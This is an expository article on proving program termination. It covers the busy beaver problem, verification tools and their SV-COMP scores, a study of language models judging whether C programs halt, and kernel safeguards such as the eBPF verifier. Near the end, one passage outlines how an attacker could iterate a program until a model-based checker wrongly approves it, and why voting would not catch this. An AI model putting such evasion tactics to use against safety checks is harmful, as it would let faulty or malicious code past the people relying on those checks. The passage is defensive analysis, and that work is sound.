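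Nearly all the deciders look for a set of states that includes the starting state, includes no halting state, and has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set never halts. For the three-bit machine, the even numbers are such a set. For a Turing machine, a decider describes the set by a pattern that the tape always fits. The set may contain many states that the machine never reaches, as long as it is easy to describe and check. One such technique, which Georgi Georgiev used in a 2003 program, settled just over 99.87% of the machines left after the simple loops.

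No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so people had to find a separate proof for each. One of them, "Skelet #1", eventually enters a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. At 10^18 steps a second, reaching the loop would take more than 10^26 years. The proof for another, "Skelet #17", took up an entire article.

Earlier work on the problem had been hard to trust. Brady checked the last four-line machines by reading long printouts, and reported that he was satisfied none of them would ever stop. Georgiev's program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code and left 43 machines undecided. In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up bbchallenge.org, where hundreds of people, most of them without academic posts, worked together on the five-line machines. At first they accepted a decider only if someone had proved it correct on paper and an independent contributor had reproduced its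 results.

In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq. Coq, since renamed Rocq, is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The proof first shows that the search misses no machine and that the deciders never give a wrong answer, and then runs the search and all the deciders inside Coq.

The first version took about 13 hours on an ordinary laptop. A later one takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, so each core handles about 5,000 machines a second. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121 lines containing the theorem and its definitions. In July 2026, contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, a different proof assistant, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude (BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR*, 2026). An error in Coq itself would therefore probably have been noticed.

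The proof does not conflict with the undecidability of halting, because the deciders only had to handle a finite list of machines. Nobody knew beforehand that the deciders could cover the whole list. Blanchard and colleagues call it lucky that no five-line machine turned out to depend on an unsolved problem in mathematics.

### Six lines and more

The same kind of reduction leaves about 33 billion six-line machines to examine. By 30 October 2026, contributors had settled all but 608 of them, counting machines as one if an answer for one would give the answer for the other, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Without that grouping, 1,303 remained. Lists on BusyBeaverWiki show that the number fell from 1,458,704 in May 2023 to 999 at the end of August 2026, then by another 202 in September. AI systems that search for proofs accounted for much of September's progress, according to that month's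 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

Running the remaining machines for longer is unlikely to settle many of them, because contributors have already run each one for at least 10^13 steps. Some six-line machines halt only after far too many steps to simulate. The record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more steps than a tower of powers 2^2^2^… whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Proving that it halts means proving rules that each summarise an enormous number of steps.

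Other machines depend on arithmetic that nobody understands well enough to tell whether they halt. The best known, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if the count of odd numbers so far ever exceeds twice the count of even numbers.

This will never happen if odd and even numbers keep turning up about equally often. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that it will happen at about 1 in 10^224,394,395, but their estimate is not a proof because it treats the sequence as random. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. More than a dozen other six-line machines pose similar problems.

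AI has helped to describe such machines but has not always determined whether they halt. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built a system that found arithmetic rules for 11 six-line machines that had no documented analysis, and proved the rules in Lean, according to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The rules replace many steps of a machine with one calculation, but nobody knows whether any of the 11 machines halts. Blanchard and colleagues, who are aware of how earlier predictions fared, predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

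Larger tables can express famous problems directly. Programmers have built a 25-line machine that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. It runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742, is true.

A 748-line machine searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms alone. So nobody can use them to prove the value of S(748) either. Later constructions have reduced the number of lines to 636, and perhaps to 432, so the program would fit on a few pages.

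### Short programs and random programs

Busy beaver researchers look for extreme cases, whereas Pérez-Acle used simulations to find out how typical programs behave. He ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it had not performed a forbidden operation by then. His programs run on a machine with a few registers that can hold whole numbers of any size.

He first ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions that use two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every program that ever performed the forbidden operation did so by step 6, so an eight-step test classified all of them correctly.

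He then drew 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all. About 1.6% of them performed the forbidden operation. At the longest length, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of these programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed only two, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Whatever its length, a typical program that performed the operation did so between steps 2 and 6.

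Longer tests did not remove every kind of error. Pérez-Acle also checked whether programs publish the same output whichever value a secret bit has. The test wrongly rejected a small share of the programs that do, up to 0.37%, however long it ran. The rejected programs publish the same endless sequence for both values, but at different speeds, so one run is ahead of the other whenever the test stops and the outputs look different.

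The results on forbidden operations suggest that long delays are rare in random programs, but they do not rule out exceptions. If none of 2.2 million random programs gets past a test, the true share that would is probably below about 1.4 in a million. Marxen and Buntrock's machine is one of 181 million, so a sample of this size would probably miss a program that rare. Pérez-Acle also left out programs whose behaviour he could not establish, and these may be more likely to perform a forbidden operation after a long delay.

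His exhaustive run covers only very simple programs. A program of four instructions has little room for nested loops, whereas a Turing machine with ten table entries can run for 47 million steps before halting.

As with random Turing machines, these rates may not hold for programs that people write, and Pérez-Acle warns that they don't show how deployed AI agents behave. To show what a purposeful program can do, he wrote one that performs the forbidden operation only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. It passed every test up to a million steps. A similar program that looked for a square of at least one million failed at step 1,001.

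He also used the diagonal argument with a time limit to write programs meant to defeat particular checkers. He tried eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran each program for the full time was always right about the program written against it, and the other seven were wrong every time.

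## Tools that reason about all states at once, and their scores on test programs

This loop counts a 64-bit number down to zero:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - 1
```

The number x can take 2^64 values, and stepping through them all at a billion a second would take centuries. The loop always ends because x is a whole number that falls by 1 at every pass, and the loop stops when x reaches 0. This one-line proof also works if x has a million bits.

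Computer scientists call a quantity that falls at every pass and cannot fall forever a ranking function. Turing suggested using one in a 1949 talk on how to check a large program. It need not be a single variable. Consider a loop that takes outside input:

```
while x > 0:
    if y > 0:  y = y - 1
    else:      x = x - 1;  y = any 64-bit input
```

Here the number 2^64·x + y falls on every pass, although neither x nor y does so alone, because y can jump up again and x stays the same on most passes. When only y falls, the number falls by 1. When x falls by 1, the term 2^64·x falls by 2^64, and y never rises by that much.

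Every loop that always ends on a finite machine has a ranking function, namely the largest number of passes the loop can still make. It is hard to write this function in a form that someone can check without running the loop. Nobody has done so for the Collatz conjecture's loop, which halves an even number, replaces an odd number x with 3x + 1, and stops at 1.

Small changes to a program can also break a proof. Suppose the countdown loop subtracts 2 instead of 1. On a machine whose 64-bit numbers cannot be negative, 1 − 2 wraps round to 2^64 − 1, so the loop never ends if x starts odd. A tool that treated x as an ordinary whole number would wrongly report that this loop always ends, because it would compute 1 − 2 as −1, which stops the loop.

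### Invariants and induction

The next program starts two 64-bit counters at 0 and adds 1 to both at every pass:

```
x = 0;  y = 0
until x = 10 and y = 11:
    x = x + 1;  y = y + 1
```

The program never halts, because x and y are always equal. The statement "x = y" is an invariant, meaning it is true at the start and every step preserves it. By induction, it is true in every reachable state, so the program can't reach the halting state, where x is 10 and y is 11. The two counters have 2^128 possible states between them, but the proof needs only two small checks, one for the start and one for a single step.

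A tool has to find the invariant before it can prove by induction that the program never halts. The statement "the program is not in the halting state" is too weak. It is true at the start, but it is also true of the state with x = 9 and y = 10, which leads to the halting state in one step. The program can never be in that state, but the tool needs the stronger statement "x = y" to rule it out.

Some tools try invariants of fixed forms, such as equalities and ranges, and others build them from failed attempts. A suitable invariant always exists, since "the state is reachable" is one, but it may have no short description. Most specialists think that checking programs with limited memory takes exponential time in the worst case. If they are right, no search for invariants can be quick for every program.

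Ranking functions often need invariants too. The loop `while x > 0: x = x - y` ends if y is always 1 but runs forever if y is always 0 and x starts positive, so a proof that it ends must include a fact about y.

### Sets of states held as formulas

If x and y are 64-bit variables, the formula "x = y" describes 2^64 states in three symbols. Symbolic model checking uses such formulas to compute the reachable states without listing them. It starts with a formula for the starting states, computes a formula for all the states reachable from them in one step, combines the two, and repeats until no new states appear.

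If the two-counter program could start from any pair of equal numbers, the starting formula would be "x = y". One step from there leads to no new states, so the search would end after one round, having covered 2^64 states. When both counters start at 0, as they actually do, each round adds only one state and the search takes 2^64 rounds. The search time therefore depends on both the size of the formulas and the number of rounds.

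Many of these tools store formulas as binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is like a flow chart that tests one bit of the state at a time and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set", with identical parts merged. For "x = y" with 64-bit numbers, the chart needs 192 tests if it alternates between the bits of x and the corresponding bits of y. If it tests all of x before any of y, it needs more than 10^19, because it must have a separate branch for each value of x.

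In their 1990 paper *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond*, Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and three colleagues used decision diagrams to check a simple pipeline circuit with on the order of 10^20 states. Visiting 10^20 states at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. The method suits circuits made of many similar parts with simple connections, but it is unsuited to multiplication. Randal Bryant, who gave the diagrams their modern form, proved that diagrams for products of n-bit numbers grow exponentially with n, whatever order the bits are tested in.

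### Bounded search with a satisfiability solver

Another tool, the bounded model checker, covers only runs of up to a chosen number of steps, k. It makes a separate copy of the program's variables for each step and builds one formula that is true when the first copy is a permitted start, each later copy follows from the one before, and something forbidden happens within those steps. A satisfiability solver then searches for values that make the formula true. It tries values for some of the bits, derives the values that must follow, and records the cause of any contradiction so that it can avoid the same contradiction later.

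The solver handles all inputs at once. Take a program that reads a 64-bit number n and enters an endless loop if 3n + 1 wraps round to 0. Only one n does this, and random testing could run for centuries without hitting it. A solver can find it one bit at a time, starting from the last. The last bit of n must be 1, or 3n + 1 would be odd. That makes the next bit 0, and the bits keep alternating, which gives n = 6,148,914,691,236,517,205.

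Such a tool cannot detect anything that happens after step k. The program from the last section that performs a forbidden operation at step 1,001 would pass any bounded search of 1,000 steps. The search is a proof only if no run can be longer than the bound, as with a loop that always makes ten passes.

The method can also prove that a program runs forever, if the formula requires two of the copies to be identical. A bound of four steps is enough for the three-bit machine that steps through 0, 2, 4, 6 and back to 0. The two-counter program doesn't repeat a state for 2^64 passes, so no practical bound would reveal its loop.

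Some formulas are too hard for the solver to solve even when the bound is small. If a program halts only when its two inputs are greater than 1 and multiply to a given 2,048-bit number, finding those inputs means factoring the number, and widely used encryption relies on nobody being able to do that.

### Merging states and splitting them again

Abstraction replaces a program with a smaller one by merging states. For the two-counter program, a tool might record only whether x equals 10 and whether y equals 11, which leaves four merged states. One merged state can lead to another if any real state in the first can lead to a real state in the second. Every run of the real program then has a counterpart in the smaller one, so if the smaller program cannot reach a forbidden state, neither can the real one.

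The small program may halt on a path where the real program does not, so the tool may raise false alarms. The small program starts in the merged state "no, no". That state includes x = 9 and y = 10, so it can lead to "yes, yes", where the program halts. To test the alarm, the tool replays the path in the real program, which goes from x = 0 and y = 0 to x = 1 and y = 1 and does not halt.

The tool then splits the merged states by adding a question that rules out this path. If it adds "is x equal to y?", the next attempt succeeds, because the answer is yes at the start and stays yes. If it adds "is x equal to 9 and y to 10?", it removes one false alarm but gets another from x = 8 and y = 9, then from 7 and 8, and so on for up to 2^64 rounds. Both questions remove the first false alarm, but a tool has no certain way to pick the one that will also prevent the later ones.

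Merging also causes a problem for termination proofs. If a tool merges any two values of x in the countdown loop, say 5 and 3, the small program can go from the merged state to 4 and back, so it seems able to run forever. Splitting merged states fixes this only once every value is separate again. Termination tools therefore combine abstraction with ranking functions. UAutomizer, from the University of Freiburg, picks one apparently endless path through the program, finds a ranking function that shows the path must end, discards every other path that the same function covers, and repeats until none are left.

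### The termination category of SV-COMP

Each of these methods fails on some short program, so experiments have to measure how often they succeed on the programs people write. The largest regular comparison is SV-COMP, the International Competition on Software Verification. The 2026 edition ran 61 tools for C on 36,402 tasks (Beyer and Strejček, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, 2026). Each task consists of a program, a property to check and the expected answer. A tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

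In the termination category the property is that the program ends for every input. The points are lopsided:

| Answer | Program always ends | Program can run forever |
|---|---|---|
| "Terminates" | +2 | −32 |
| "Does not terminate" | −16 | +1 with a confirmed witness, otherwise 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

Under these rules, a tool should give an answer only if it is more than about 94% likely to be correct, and otherwise return "unknown". A witness is a graph with a circuit in it that describes an endless run. A separate program, called a validator, checks the witness. Beyer and Strejček explain that a "terminates" answer needs no confirmed witness because too few validators can check one so far. Such an answer earns its two points whenever it matches the expected answer, even if the tool has no proof.

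The winner, PROTON from Tata Consultancy Services, also won the category in 2024, according to SV-COMP's *13th Competition on Software Verification* (2024), and in 2025. It uses a bounded model checker to look for recurring loop states, which prove that a program can run forever. When it finds none, it falls back on what Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, describe as "high-confidence termination checks" from another tool. These checks are enough to win points, but they don't give the guarantee that a ranking function does.

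The latest results are in SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026). PROTON came first in the termination category, followed by UAutomizer and by AProVE, from RWTH Aachen, which scored 2,077. Two smaller sets of termination tasks, taken from real software and scored elsewhere in the competition, give a different picture:

| Programs | Maximum score | PROTON | UAutomizer |
|---|---|---|---|
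| Termination category (2,146) | 3,734 | 3,368 | 2,616 |
| Linux device drivers (215) | 257 | 37 | 201 |
| uthash, a C library for hash tables (32) | 64 | 54 | 0 |

A tool's score on one collection of programs is evidently a poor guide to its score on another. PROTON got 90% of the available points in the main category but only 14% on the drivers, most of which can run forever. UAutomizer did well on the drivers but got no points on uthash, although it has won the competition's overall ranking every year since 2023, according to Ultimate, the project behind it.

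A few programs can also have a large effect on the totals, because the termination category has four subcategories of very different sizes and each contributes a quarter of the score. In 2026 the tool Graves-CPA earned 1,677 points in the two largest subcategories. It lost 115 points on the 34 programs in the smallest, which test exact bit-level arithmetic like the wrap-around in the countdown example. Its weighted total was −994.

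The test programs are public, so developers know them in advance. During a training phase, the organisers run each tool on them, publish the results, and let the teams fix bugs and resubmit. This helps the teams improve their tools, but the final scores may overstate how well the tools would do on unfamiliar code.

### Language models on the same programs

Sultan and colleagues, a group based mainly at Meta, gave five language models the 2025 termination tasks, which consist of 2,328 C programs, 65.6% of which always end. Four of the models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Meta's CWM and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fifth, GPT-4o, does not, and served as a baseline.

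The prompt contained the program with numbered lines, two solved examples and an outline of the scoring. It included a warning that wrongly answering "terminates" would carry the largest penalty, and advice to answer "unknown" if unsure. If the model answered "does not terminate", it also had to write a witness graph, which the researchers checked with UAutomizer. In one of the solved examples, the program reads a number x and adds 2 to it as long as it is even. The witness graph goes from the start of the program to the head of the loop, enters the loop on the assumption that x is even, and returns to the head after adding 2.

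Each model answered 20 times for every program. The researchers scored the answers in two ways. In the single-answer test they drew one of the 20 at random. In the voting test they drew ten and accepted a verdict only if all the answers agreed, ignoring any "unknown" among them. Any disagreement counted as "unknown". They repeated the draws 100 times and averaged the scores:

| Model | Single answer | Unanimous vote of ten |
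|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum possible score was 4,079. In the official competition, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind PROTON, although nobody had built or tuned them for this task. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

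Voting helped because a wrong answer lowers the score far more than "unknown" does, and most of the models rarely abstained without it. Despite the advice in the prompt, GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 0.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.3% and Qwen3-32B 2%, compared with 6% for CWM and 26% for GPT-4o. Voting raised the share of "unknown" answers to 3% for GPT-5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23% for Qwen3-32B, whose score rose by 2,670 points. Disagreement among ten answers from these models is a better guide to how likely they are to be wrong than a single answer is.

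The ranking is less reliable than it appears in the table. The scores use the same weighting as the competition, so one wrong "terminates" on one of the 34 bit-level programs loses about 550 points. GPT-5 finished 165 points behind PROTON and 186 ahead of UAutomizer, so one more such mistake would have put it well below UAutomizer. The conditions also differed, since the verification tools ran within the competition's limits on ordinary processors, while the models ran on much more expensive hardware and answered many times. On the other hand, the models' witnesses had to pass a single validator, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it.

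The models often failed to produce a valid witness. GPT-5 produced one for 41.4% of the non-terminating programs that it identified correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 40.7%, and the other three models for between 25% and 31%. Formatting errors explain little of this, since they appeared in none of GPT-5's graphs and only about 5% of Claude's. Most of the rejected graphs were well formed but did not describe an endless run that the validator could confirm.

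Failures to produce a valid witness barely lower the scores, because a correct "does not terminate" is worth one point and a correct "terminates" is worth two. Before weighting, a model that classified every program correctly but never produced a valid witness would still get 79% of the points.

Sultan and colleagues also asked models for a simpler kind of evidence, the condition on the inputs under which a program runs forever, such as "x is even" for the loop above. On 40 short programs with at most two inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition 87% of the time and a valid witness graph 80% of the time. On 40 harder programs that involve squares and products, it gave the right condition 77% of the time.

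A theorem prover graded the model's condition only by comparing it with one that people had worked out beforehand. A program that nobody has analysed has no such reference condition, so someone would still have to prove that the model's condition makes the program run forever.

### Longer programs, threads and familiar code

All the models did worse on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly judged to terminate averaged 4,422 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Those it wrongly judged to terminate, the most heavily penalized mistake, averaged 13,492 tokens. Sultan and colleagues treat length as a rough stand-in for complexity and don't claim that it causes the errors. Even the longest program in the collection has fewer than 100,000 tokens, which is small by the standards of commercial software.

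GPT-5's mistakes were also concentrated in certain kinds of program. It failed on about 15% of programs that run several threads at once, mostly by wrongly reporting that they could run forever. Threads are a well-known cause of state explosion, but the study did not test whether that explains the failures. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on ordinary loops, arrays and recursion. About a quarter of the collection is "product lines", families of closely related program variants, on which it failed 1.3% of the time. Because these variants are so similar, succeeding on them is weaker evidence than succeeding on the same number of unrelated programs.

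The models may have seen the programs and expected answers during training, since both are public. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because scores fall as programs get longer, GPT-4o did much worse, the models could state conditions in a format not available online, and renaming functions and variables did not lower scores. These arguments are reasonable, but none is decisive. For example, a model might remember short programs better than long ones, and the renaming test used a different, smaller benchmark. The researchers left systematic tests with rewritten programs for future work.

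That smaller benchmark comes from *CWM* (2025), in which Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team introduced a model of the same name. The team trained CWM partly on records of running code, including more than 120 million Python functions with the values of their variables after each line, hoping it would learn what programs do as well as what they look like. In one test, the model had to predict whether Python functions translated from SV-COMP and a database of termination problems would terminate. According to Sultan and colleagues, CWM and Qwen3 performed strongly on this test, but its problems were easier than those in the full competition.

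Sultan and colleagues note that language models compete with specialised tools on an undecidable problem but lag behind them on decidable ones like satisfiability. They offer two explanations, of which the source of the tests seems more likely to matter. People mostly generate satisfiability and planning tests artificially, whereas the SV-COMP collection grew out of contributions from many researchers and is closer to ordinary code. They also suggest that undecidable problems call for rules of thumb more than exhaustive search, which may suit language models, but undecidability does not make any particular set of 2,328 programs hard.

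### Why a prediction is not a proof

When a model answers only "terminates", the only reason to believe it is the model's record on other programs. A reader can check a ranking function without trusting whoever proposed it. For the countdown loop, the reader would confirm that x falls on each pass and that the loop stops at 0.

The difference in reliability between a model's predictions and proofs grows with the size of the system. If a model is right for 98% of loops and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 loops it approves all end is about 13%. If each of the 100 loops has a valid proof that it ends, they all end.

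Programs that search for proofs can also have bugs. *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026), a set of slides on a July 2026 competition for termination tools, lists a faulty termination proof by AProVE. Because of such bugs, competitions use separate validators, which are simpler than the tools they check. The same arrangement works for language models. Sultan and colleagues mention earlier research in which models proposed ranking functions, and they recommend pairing models with symbolic proof checkers in practice. A wrong guess then wastes some computing time but does not lead anyone to approve a faulty program.

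Benchmarks are also limited to programs whose answers are already known, because a competition needs the expected answer for each task. This excludes a program that halts only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, as well as any program so tangled that no person or tool has worked out what it does.

Someone who wants to get a harmful program past a checker can aim for such cases. They can also look up where a model makes most of its mistakes, write a program with several threads, and keep changing it until the model gives the wrong answer. An average score on test programs chosen for other purposes does not predict how often this would work.

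Under such an attack, a sound tool runs out of time or returns "unknown", and whoever relies on it can refuse to run the program. The two best language models in this study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never answered "unknown" themselves. A vote over ten answers can produce "unknown", but only if the answers differ. If a program misleads a model in the same way every time, all ten answers agree and the vote returns the same wrong answer.

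## How deployed software is kept from running forever or failing

In 2022 a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, let outsiders trap a connection in an endless loop. One of its functions repeats a calculation until a value reaches 1, but with invalid parameters it never does. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) lists similar flaws in the Linux kernel, the network analyser Wireshark and the graphics program Blender. Programmers try to prevent such failures by limiting what programs may do, proving important programs correct, or searching existing code for loops that can run forever.

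### Limits on loops and running time

The simplest limit is a coding rule. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published ten rules for safety-critical code. One requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound that a tool can easily prove, and another bans recursion, in which a function calls itself. A loop that follows a chain of records through memory needs a counter that stops it after, say, 10,000 records, in case the chain leads back to its start. The programmer has to choose that number and decide what the program does at that point. A program that follows the loop rule can still run for a very long time. Three nested loops of a million passes each make 10^18 passes, which take over 30 years at a billion a second.

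A watchdog timer can be used with any loop, bounded or not. It is a hardware counter that restarts the computer when it reaches zero, and working software keeps resetting it before then. If the software gets stuck, the restart ends the loop, but the computer loses its unfinished work, and the same input may trigger the loop again. The timer also can't stop an endless loop that includes the instruction to reset it.

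Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can store and run programs, charges a fee for every instruction, measured in units called gas. The sender of a transaction sets a maximum. If the gas runs out, the program stops and the network undoes its changes, but the sender still pays. Nobody therefore has to predict whether a program would stop on its own. No checker that is always correct could do that much faster than by running the program. *Fusaka Update* (Wahrstätter, 2025) announced a cap of 2^24 gas, about 16.8 million, on each transaction. An addition costs 3 gas, so one transaction can perform at most about 5.6 million additions.

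A second limit applies to each block of transactions. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2026), this limit has risen from 30 million gas to 60 million. The Defiant's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Enters Final Devnet Phase With 200M Gas-Limit Target* reported plans to raise it to at least 200 million.

Gas guarantees that a program stops, but the program may stop before finishing its work. A program that pays everyone on a list may work for years, then fail every time once the list is so long that paying everyone would exceed the cap. The developer has to foresee this and spread the payments over several transactions. Wahrstätter advised anyone who relied on very large transactions to check them against the new cap.

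### How the eBPF verifier explores a program

Linux lets administrators load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic, measure performance and enforce security rules. A program that never ends could hang the whole machine, so a verifier checks each program before the kernel loads it. The verifier rejects any program that it cannot prove is safe, which includes proving that the program will end.

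The verifier simulates the program one instruction at a time. For each register it records a range of possible values and which individual bits are certain, so one simulated state stands for many real ones. When a conditional jump could go either way, the verifier follows one path to the end and then comes back for the other. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page illustrates this with a program of six instructions, here in simplified notation:

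```
0: r0 = a random number
1: r1 = 0
2: if r0 = 0, go to 4
3: r0 = 1
4: r0 = r1
5: exit
```

The verifier first assumes that r0 is not 0 and simulates all six instructions. At instruction 4 it saves the state, in which r0 is 1 and r1 is 0. Then it goes back to the jump and assumes that r0 is 0, which leads straight to instruction 4 with r0 and r1 both 0. The two states differ in r0, but instruction 4 overwrites r0 before anything reads it, so the difference cannot matter. The verifier drops the second path, having simulated six instructions instead of eight.

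This shortcut is called pruning. The saved state must cover the new one but need not equal it. For example, if the verifier has already approved the rest of the program for every r1 from 0 to 10, it need not check it again for r1 = 0. It uses a saved state only when every path from that state has reached the exit. Otherwise, an endless loop could pass as safe on its second round because its state would match the one saved on the first.

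Pruning is the verifier's main defence against state explosion, according to *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025), developers' slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference. Twenty consecutive conditional jumps can create about a million paths, but the verifier simulates only a few of them if the paths keep converging on equivalent states.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the BPF verifier simulates at most one million instructions, counted over all paths. If it has not finished by then, it rejects the program.

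### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

The verifier has no ranking functions. It checks an ordinary loop by simulating every pass, even for a countdown loop like the one in the previous section. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, measured how quickly this uses up the budget. They also tested programs with a series of branches, each of which may add a different power of two to a running total:

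| Test program | Size | Simulated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown loop | 10,000 passes | 30,013 |
| Countdown loop | 50,000 passes | 150,013 |
| Countdown loop | 350,000 passes | over 1 million, rejected |
| Series of branches | 8 | 1,544 |
| Series of branches | 16 | 393,224 |
| Series of branches | 18 | over 1 million, rejected |

Pruning does not help with the branches, because each combination produces a different total and the states never match.

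Programmers can spare the verifier from simulating every pass of a loop by using an iterator, a kernel routine that returns items one at a time and always runs out. The verifier then assumes that the loop ends and only has to show that each pass is safe. It simulates passes until a new state falls within a saved one, which makes the saved states an invariant. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that branches inside the loop often prevent this, and the verifier then stops at the limit without finishing the check.

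The verifier also rejects some programs because of paths that can never run. Suppose it has recorded that r1 lies between 0 and 15 and, separately, that its bits make it exactly 15. The program jumps if r1 is at most 10. An older version of the verifier compared only the range with 10, so it followed the jump and narrowed the range to 0–10. It then used the bits to raise the minimum to 15, which gave a range from 15 to 10. No value fits that range, so the path is impossible, but the verifier reset the range to all 64-bit values and kept checking the path. Checking code on an impossible path can use up the budget, and the code can look dangerous once the verifier has lost the range information.

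Vishwanathan and colleagues say that faults of this kind have been a problem for more than three years. In one incident, valid programs from the networking tool Cilium were rejected after a reboot, which cut off a whole cluster of machines.

The remedy is a quick check, before the verifier follows a path, that at least one number fits all the recorded facts. The loops and branches in the table all lay on an impossible path, so with the check the verifier simulated only 10 instructions for each program, whatever its size. The check slowed verification by 1.48% on average, and its central routine is now part of Linux. The check does not reduce the work of verifying a long loop on a path that can run.

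Developers usually get round a rejection by rewriting the program. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, collected 72 such changes from three large eBPF projects and confirmed that every original program was safe. In 27 cases the program had exceeded one of the verifier's limits, and the developers had to split or simplify it. The authors of BMC, which speeds up a popular data cache, had to divide what should have been two programs into seven. (Linux has since raised the limit.)

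The eBPF verifier can also reject small programs. One example in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) reads a number, adds 1 and returns the last bit. The verifier rejects it when the compiler runs without optimisation, because the compiled code no longer makes clear that one of the values is a memory address.

Jia and colleagues propose dropping the verifier. Programs for their system, Rex, are written in the safe subset of Rust, whose compiler enforces memory safety, and a watchdog timer stops any program that runs too long. Users must trust the Rust compiler and accept that the timer may stop a program partway through its work.

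A bug in the eBPF verifier can let an unsafe program into the kernel. Attackers have exploited such bugs, and kernel developers responded by barring ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by default. Researchers have proved that the verifier's rules for arithmetic and jumps are sound, but *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* reported in 2024 that nobody had verified the whole verifier.

### Programs proved correct

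For critical software that changes slowly, a team can prove the program itself correct. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system core reduced to a few services, such as managing memory and passing messages). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof, checked by the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's C code meets its specification. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it returns, but programs running on top of it may still loop forever.

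The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The work took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Each line of C therefore required about 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day. The ratio of proof to code is similar for other kernels. According to *PROMISE* (2026), a paper on automating such proofs, the CertiKOS project contains nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of kernel code.

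The seL4 team assumed, without proof, that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. Later work removed the need to assume this of the compiler for some processors by comparing the compiled program with the C code. The assumption about the hardware remains because no proof about a program can rule out a faulty chip.

Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot, Radhia Cousot and colleagues developed in Paris, proves less about a program, but automatically. It checks for run-time errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and access outside an array. Like the eBPF verifier, it tracks sets of possible values, and it is sound for these errors. In 2003 it analysed the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. It proved that none of these errors could occur, but not that the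 software flies the aircraft correctly.

The short running time does not include the work of adapting the tool. An early version raised about 1,200 false alarms on software of this type, and the developers reduced them to 11 or fewer by adding methods for analysing the calculations such programs perform, such as digital filters. The software was also unusually regular. Airbus generated most of it from diagrams, and it used no recursion and allocated no memory while running. An analyser tuned in this way may raise many more alarms on a web browser.

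### Tools run over existing code

Most code comes from programmers who never expected anyone to verify it. At Microsoft, Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko built Terminator to prove that the routines in Windows device drivers always return, because a driver that hangs can freeze the computer. In 2006 they reported that it could handle code fragments of more than 20,000 lines. In a 2011 overview, they argued that undecidability had led people to give up too early on termination proofs. Vanegue and colleagues note that Terminator raises false alarms because it considers some runs that cannot occur. They also note that outsiders cannot repeat the tests because the drivers' code is not public.

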